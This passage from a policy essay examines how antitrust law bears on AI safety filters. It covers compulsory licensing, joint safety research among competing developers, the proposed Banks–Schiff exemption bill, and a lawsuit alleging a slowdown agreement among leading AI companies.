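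A refusal can also reduce safety. If F has to leave the market, some of its customers may move to downloadable models with no working filter.

### What a court or regulator could order

A court could order A to license its patents. The best evidence that this can work comes from a 1956 settlement in which AT&T agreed to license all its patents, more than 7,800, free of charge. Research by Martin Watzinger and colleagues, cited by Corrigan, found a 15 percent increase in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications, but no such benefit in telecommunications equipment, where AT&T kept its monopoly. A licence alone would not give F a filter, because F would still need training data, months of work and the regulator's approval.

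An order to sell the filter at a set price would help F sooner. Suppose the filter costs A $30 million a year to develop and $0.10 per 1,000 answers to run, and developers screen 60 billion answers a year. Development then adds $0.50 per 1,000 answers, so a price of $0.60 would cover A's costs before any profit. The regulator would have to check A's cost figures, because A could justify a higher price by counting general research as filter development.

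A dominant company can argue over such a price for years, as Microsoft did. In 2004 the European Commission ordered it to give competitors, on reasonable terms, the information their servers needed to work with Windows. Microsoft first asked for 2.98 percent of a competitor's revenue from the product. In October 2007 it accepted a single payment of €10,000. The Commission fined it €899 million for overcharging in the meantime, and a court later reduced the fine to €860 million.

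An interoperability order would let F connect another company's filter as soon as the regulator approved one. It would not affect A's price until then.

Separation would require A to sell its filter business to an independent owner. The new owner would have no reason to favour A's model, but it could charge every developer a monopoly price. Separation could also reduce safety if the people who build the filter rely on daily contact with the people who train the model. Courts are wary of ordering separation. A judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft in 2000, and an appeals court overturned the order a year later.

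Amending the rule to accept equivalent safeguards deals with the cause without anyone having to set a price for A's filter. Something similar happened with plastic conduit, which the fire association approved for buildings of less than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987, the year before the Supreme Court ruled.

In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Chilson (2025) called overregulation the biggest threat to competition in AI and urged lawmakers to clear old regulatory barriers. His concern applies in F's case, because the rule created A's monopoly. But repealing the rule would also remove the protection it gives the public, while amending it to accept a second safeguard could keep that protection. The main obstacle is political, since A may lobby against any amendment with the same immunity it had when it lobbied for the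 rule.

F would do best if A had to sell at a provisional price while the regulator tested other safeguards. A court could order the sale, but only the regulator or the legislature can change the rule.

### How long a case takes

Earlier disputes suggest that F could wait years for a court:

| Dispute | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon's unfilled orders, before regulators | Complaints in late 1999 | Penalties and monitoring by March 2000 | A few months |
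| Verizon's unfilled orders, in court | Lawsuit in March 2000 | Verizon won in January 2004 | Almost 4 years |
| Android Auto | Enel's request in September 2018 | EU judgment in February 2025 | More than 6 years |
| Plastic conduit | Lawsuit in October 1981 | Supreme Court ruling in June 1988 | Almost 7 years |
| Information about Windows for competing servers | Request in September 1998 | Acceptable terms in October 2007 | 9 years |
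| Break-up of AT&T | Lawsuit in November 1974 | Separation in January 1984 | 9 years |

If F sells 50 billion answers a year and loses $1 on every 1,000, it loses $50 million a year, or $300 million over six years. Few investors would cover that loss in the hope of winning damages. The Android Auto case was still not over after six years, because the Court of Justice only interpreted the law and sent the dispute back to an Italian court.

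The DMA is faster, but not fast enough for F. The Commission opened its investigations of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services on November 18, 2025 and designated both companies almost 13 months later, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*. The companies have six more months to comply, so their duties will begin in June 2027.

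Temporary orders can come much sooner. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would keep competing AI chatbots off WhatsApp from the following January, and Italy's competition authority suspended those terms in December. To get such an order, F would have to show that it faced urgent harm and had a good chance of winning. In the United States, the decision in Verizon's favour makes a good chance of winning difficult to show.

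Verizon's regulators acted quickly because they already had rules on access and could measure whether the company followed them. Verizon paid $3 million to the Treasury, owed its competitors $10 million, and had to report its performance weekly to one regulator and daily to the other. By July 2000 both regulators had ended their special monitoring. The US Supreme Court cited this regulatory response as a reason for courts not to intervene, because a regulator should supervise the details of a duty to share.

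A safety law could give its regulator the same tools:

> (1) Nothing in this Act limits the antitrust laws. (2) While only one supplier offers an approved safety layer, that supplier must sell it to every covered developer, with the same speed, updates and support that it gives its own products. (3) If the two sides do not agree on terms within 30 days, the regulator must set provisional terms within another 30 days, which apply during any appeal. (4) A supplier that refuses access for security reasons must identify the specific danger and offer the safest form of access that would let the developer comply. (5) Until the developer has access, it may use any other safeguard that the regulator considers adequate.

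Without the first clause, a court might decide that the safety law had replaced antitrust law in this market. The 1996 telecommunications law had a similar clause, which preserved existing antitrust claims but did not create new ones. F would therefore depend mainly on the other four clauses, and the regulator would need enough staff to meet the deadlines.

Under the second clause, a company that knows it will have to share its filter with competitors may spend less on developing it. The provisional price should therefore give A a fair return on the money it risked, including money spent on filters that failed. The duty to share should end when a second independent supplier wins approval and has enough capacity to serve the developers that want to leave A.

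## Sharing safety technology among competing developers

Developers can avoid depending on a single supplier by developing safety technology together, or by agreeing early to license it to one another. If five developers jointly own a safety filter, none can cut off the other four, and each pays only part of the development cost. But agreements among competitors can break antitrust law even if none of them is dominant, and a developer left out of the group may still be denied the technology.

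### Which forms of sharing are safest

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever benefits the companies claim. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

When courts weigh an agreement between competitors, safety counts for less than a developer might expect. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that a company cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Developers can therefore defend a joint test on the grounds that it improves their products, but they would have trouble defending an agreement to delay releasing models.

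| What developers do together | Risk under US law | What increases the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share threat information | Low | Adding prices, customer lists or release plans |
| Test each other's models | Low for public models | Revealing unreleased products |
| Research a safeguard | Usually low | All the leading developers join and stop their own research |
| Pool patents | Low if a filter needs all of them | Including patents on competing methods |
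| Agree to delay or limit models | High | No government order behind the agreement |

Sharing threat information can help developers stop distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. A developer that notices a suspicious account could send others the account's network address and hashes of its prompts, which are short codes computed from the text. Other developers can hash their own incoming prompts and look for matches without revealing what ordinary customers wrote. An attacker can avoid a match by changing one word, so the network address and patterns of behaviour matter too.

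None of this information reveals prices or business plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing similar information about cyberattacks was "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition", according to Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024). Even so, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, though they had discussed how to identify it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

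OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have stopped there because they feared regulators. The caution is reasonable, since a company that tests a rival's unreleased model learns what the rival will sell next. An independent tester could examine both companies' unreleased models and pass on only the safety results.

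Joint research saves money, but it can remove developers' incentive to do it. Suppose a better filter would cost $8 million to develop and $5 million for each of four developers to install. Customers would not pay extra for it, but the regulator would require it once it existed. A developer that invented it alone could license it to the other three for $10 million each and gain $17 million after its own costs. If the four had agreed to license all safety inventions to each other free of charge, the inventor would lose $13 million. If they also split the research cost, each would still lose $7 million, so all four would prefer that nobody did the research.

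The incentive changes if the law already requires the better filter. Every developer then needs the filter, and working together cuts each developer's research bill from $8 million to $2 million. Joint research is therefore less likely to hold back safety when developers must meet a fixed requirement than when the regulator is still waiting to see what is possible.

A patent pool lowers royalties if a filter needs every patent in it, but raises them if the patents cover competing methods. In the earlier example of screening a million answers, two owners of equally good methods would undercut each other until the royalty was close to zero, while a pool of both methods could charge $60.

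In 1998, the FTC accused two makers of eye-surgery lasers, Summit and VISX, of running such a pool. Safety approval had reduced the market to these two suppliers, since no other company had federal approval to sell lasers for correcting vision. Their pool collected $250 each time a surgeon used either company's machine, and it removed the remaining competition between them. The companies then dissolved the pool.

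Agreements to delay or limit products carry the most antitrust risk. Felstead considers a scheme in which developers tell each other when a model fails a safety threshold, and all stop work on that type of model until they have reduced the danger. He thinks it might be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, which is a classic violation.

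### The carmakers' agreement on pollution controls

In 1955 American carmakers agreed to license their pollution-control patents to one another. They allegedly also agreed on the timing of pollution controls. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, charging that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying patents from others, according to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*.

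The government alleged that the companies had agreed to install new devices only on the same dates. In 1964 the carmakers told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. State law made such controls compulsory once officials had approved two devices, and that summer California approved four, all from companies outside the car industry. The carmakers then said they could fit exhaust controls to their 1966 models.

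This is useful evidence for a drafter who wants to keep outside suppliers in the market. Without their devices, California would have had to rely on the carmakers' claims about what was possible. But the outsiders gained little from their success. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the Detroit carmakers had rejected exhaust systems from two of them, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry, and used their own.

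The suit also accused the carmakers of using their agreement to limit what they paid outside companies for patents. An inventor whose potential buyers do not bid against each other may have to accept a low price or give up. If the largest AI developers jointly decided what to pay for filters, they could drive out the independent suppliers that smaller developers rely on.

The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. They settled in October 1969 without a trial, so no court decided whether they had delayed anything. Later private suits did not resolve the question either. The plaintiffs conceded that they did not need to prove any specific delay, according to a 1973 ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*.

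The settlement was a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. It barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to take a common position before regulators, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let restrictions lapse, but the court withdrew its approval because the department had not filed the public explanation the law required.

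In November 1982, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California issued a looser version, the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which expired five years later. It still barred the companies from agreeing to delay installing a device or not to give regulators separate statements, but it expressly allowed otherwise lawful joint research. The companies had to notify the Justice Department of certain agreements, including those to share future patents or to jointly assess the value of an outsider's patents.

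The decree required the carmakers to grant a royalty-free licence for patents covered by the 1955 agreement to anyone who asked in writing. It also required their trade association to give the Environmental Protection Agency copies of technical reports that the companies had exchanged. Both measures suit an AI law, because the licences open a private exchange to newcomers and the reports let the regulator see what the industry already knows.

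European carmakers later made a similar mistake. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but agreed not to compete on this. The Commission did not object to them standardising the filler opening for the cleaning fluid or developing control software together. AI developers can likewise share an interface or a test, but should not agree not to exceed the legal minimum.

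### American law in 2026

Until December 2024, companies planning a joint project could consult guidelines the Justice Department and the FTC published in 2000. The guidelines included "safety zones" for projects the agencies would not normally challenge. One covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. Another covered research if at least three independent groups could do comparable work. Felstead recounts that the agencies withdrew the guidelines because the document relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

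The loss probably matters most to small developers. Several start-ups building a filter together could have stayed well below 20 percent and avoided paying for a detailed legal opinion, while a project that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly have exceeded that threshold.

In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on replacing the guidelines. RAND, the Mercatus Center's Alden Abbott and several others urged them to address AI safety, according to Just Security. In November, antitrust experts were still asking for such guidance.

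Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A federal statute on cooperative research requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. If companies that have notified the government of their venture lose an antitrust suit, they pay the plaintiffs' actual losses instead of triple that amount. The statute does not cover agreements to restrict output. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance.

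Just Security argues that the statute suits formal contracts better than urgent conversations between researchers, and that a government review often takes months. These are serious problems when developers need to warn each other about a newly discovered attack, but less so for a shared filter, which would take months to build and need a contract anyway.

### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

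On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would create an antitrust exemption for work on AI security. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. The Banks–Schiff bill will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes it first.

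A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, covers six kinds of risk, including help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and theft or distillation by China and certain other countries. It does not cover most everyday harms, such as a chatbot's bad advice to someone in distress. Developers that shared a safeguard against those harms would still have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

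For the listed risks, the bill has two exemptions:

| | Sharing information or assistance | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Justice Department | Not required | Required in advance |
| Government approval | Not required | Not required |
| Explicit ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts | Yes | No |
| Time limit | None | None |
| Public record | None required | The notice stays secret |

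The exemption for sharing covers "assistance", which includes software, data and staff, so one developer could give another its filter. It is less clear whether developers could set a common royalty, because the exemption does not permit price-fixing, so those forming a patent pool would still need legal advice. The ban on boycotts helps smaller firms, because a group that shared a filter among its members and jointly refused it to a smaller firm could not rely on the exemption.

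Two developers that agreed to withhold the filter from F might try the other exemption, which lets companies agree to limit the "release, deployment, use" of AI to reduce a listed risk. A filter is itself an AI model, and the developers could argue that giving it to F would help attackers study it. They would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose. That test is demanding, but the notice is secret, so F would learn of it only if F sued or someone told it.

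Under the bill, the companies' motives also matter far more than their agreement's effect on customers. If they proved a pure motive, the Attorney General could stop the agreement only by showing that it would probably increase the listed risks overall. The companies might therefore be allowed to agree to an unnecessary two-year delay if they were sincere. The Justice Department would receive notice of the agreement but would have no waiting period in which to study it.

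People who helped develop the proposal argue in Just Security that abuse is highly unlikely because the companies bear the burden of proof. This requirement is a stronger safeguard for sharing safety technology than for delaying launches. Engineers can show that they exchanged a list of attacks and used it to fix a filter. But a company that postpones an expensive launch also saves money and avoids being overtaken, and those motives are hard to separate from concern about safety.

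### The dispute over an exemption

In an essay on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the leading developers to cooperate on slowing their progress. He wanted the U.S. government to mediate their discussions "or at least enable" them, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). He thought some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

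Supporters of an exemption argue that current law deters useful work even when it would be legal. A company's lawyers gain nothing by approving a risky conversation and may be blamed if someone sues. The burden is heavier for a start-up with no antitrust lawyer. OpenAI did weeks of joint work despite the legal uncertainty, which suggests that large companies can tolerate a risk that might keep smaller ones away.

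Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute. Only a handful of experts were invited to contribute, so their answers are more useful for showing the range of arguments than for judging how widely each view is held.

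Antitrust guidance tells companies when the federal agencies are likely to sue, but it cannot bind customers or competitors who bring their own cases. Congress faced the same problem with sharing information about cyberattacks. The agencies issued a reassuring statement in 2014, but Congress still passed a law in 2015 to protect the sharing of certain information.

Others see the request as an attempt to form a cartel. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, although Amodei had called for a narrow one. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both stricter regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

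A company could sincerely want both legislation and voluntary cooperation, since legislation takes years and it might want to cooperate in the meantime. A slowdown among the leading developers would also reduce their advantage by giving outsiders time to catch up. But the leaders could still profit by spending less on competing with each other. They would gain much more if they then persuaded a regulator to impose the same delay on everyone else, or withheld their shared safeguards from outsiders.

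On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down, which reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance.

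The subscribers have a difficult case. Executives can publicly support the same idea without committing their companies to anything, and the law normally protects a request to the government for a waiver as political activity. The subscribers would also have to show that AI improved more slowly than it otherwise would have. Their best evidence may be OpenAI's confirmation that it was already working with its rivals, but that work could have been on joint tests rather than a slowdown.

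The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. This is a fair answer to the demand for an antitrust exemption covering joint delays, because a regulator could order any necessary delay, hear from smaller developers first and set an end date. The companies would reply that a regulator may act too late, which is a reasonable objection until the United States has a regulator with the power to order delays.

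The suit could still discourage useful cooperation, because it cites Amodei's call for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Lawyers might therefore advise developers not to ask publicly whether a joint project is legal. A safety law can reduce that fear by stating which joint projects it permits.

### Opening joint projects to smaller firms

Smaller developers currently have little access to joint safety work. The Frontier Model Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no start-ups. If such a group developed the easiest way to comply with a mandate, its members would together become the sole supplier.

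A legislature does not need to exempt these projects from antitrust law completely. It can give them the same protection as the cooperative research statute, in return for letting others in:

> (1) Developers may jointly develop, test and license safety layers if any developer may join on the same terms, including one too small for this Act's main duties. (2) Members pay in proportion to their use. They must license the results to any non-member at a published price that covers a fair share of the cost. (3) Every member remains free to do its own research, buy from outside suppliers and exceed any legal requirement. (4) Members may not exchange prices, customer lists or release plans. (5) A court must apply the rule of reason to a project that meets these conditions and may award only actual damages. (6) This section does not cover agreements to delay or limit an AI model. The regulator may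 order a delay if the danger requires one, and must publish the order and its end date.

If six developers split a $30 million filter programme equally, each pays $5 million. Under the payment rule in the second clause, a small developer that screens 1 percent of the answers would pay $300,000. The price for latecomers should also cover a share of the money spent on failed methods, as a sole supplier's provisional price should.

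Even when every company joins a shared project on the same terms, the largest members can still have more influence over it. They may design a filter that needs more computing power than a start-up can afford. The project could give each company one vote, however much it pays, and test every version of the filter on a small developer's system before release.

The third clause protects outside suppliers as well as members. Developers could still buy a better filter from an independent company, and each would negotiate its own price.

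If the project shares each new way around the safeguards with every member, one careless member could leak it. The regulator could instead send every developer the information needed to block the attack, such as an updated filter, and give the full attack method only to those with adequate security. A small developer that could not afford such security could use the filter on a server that the project runs, without seeing the filter's weights.
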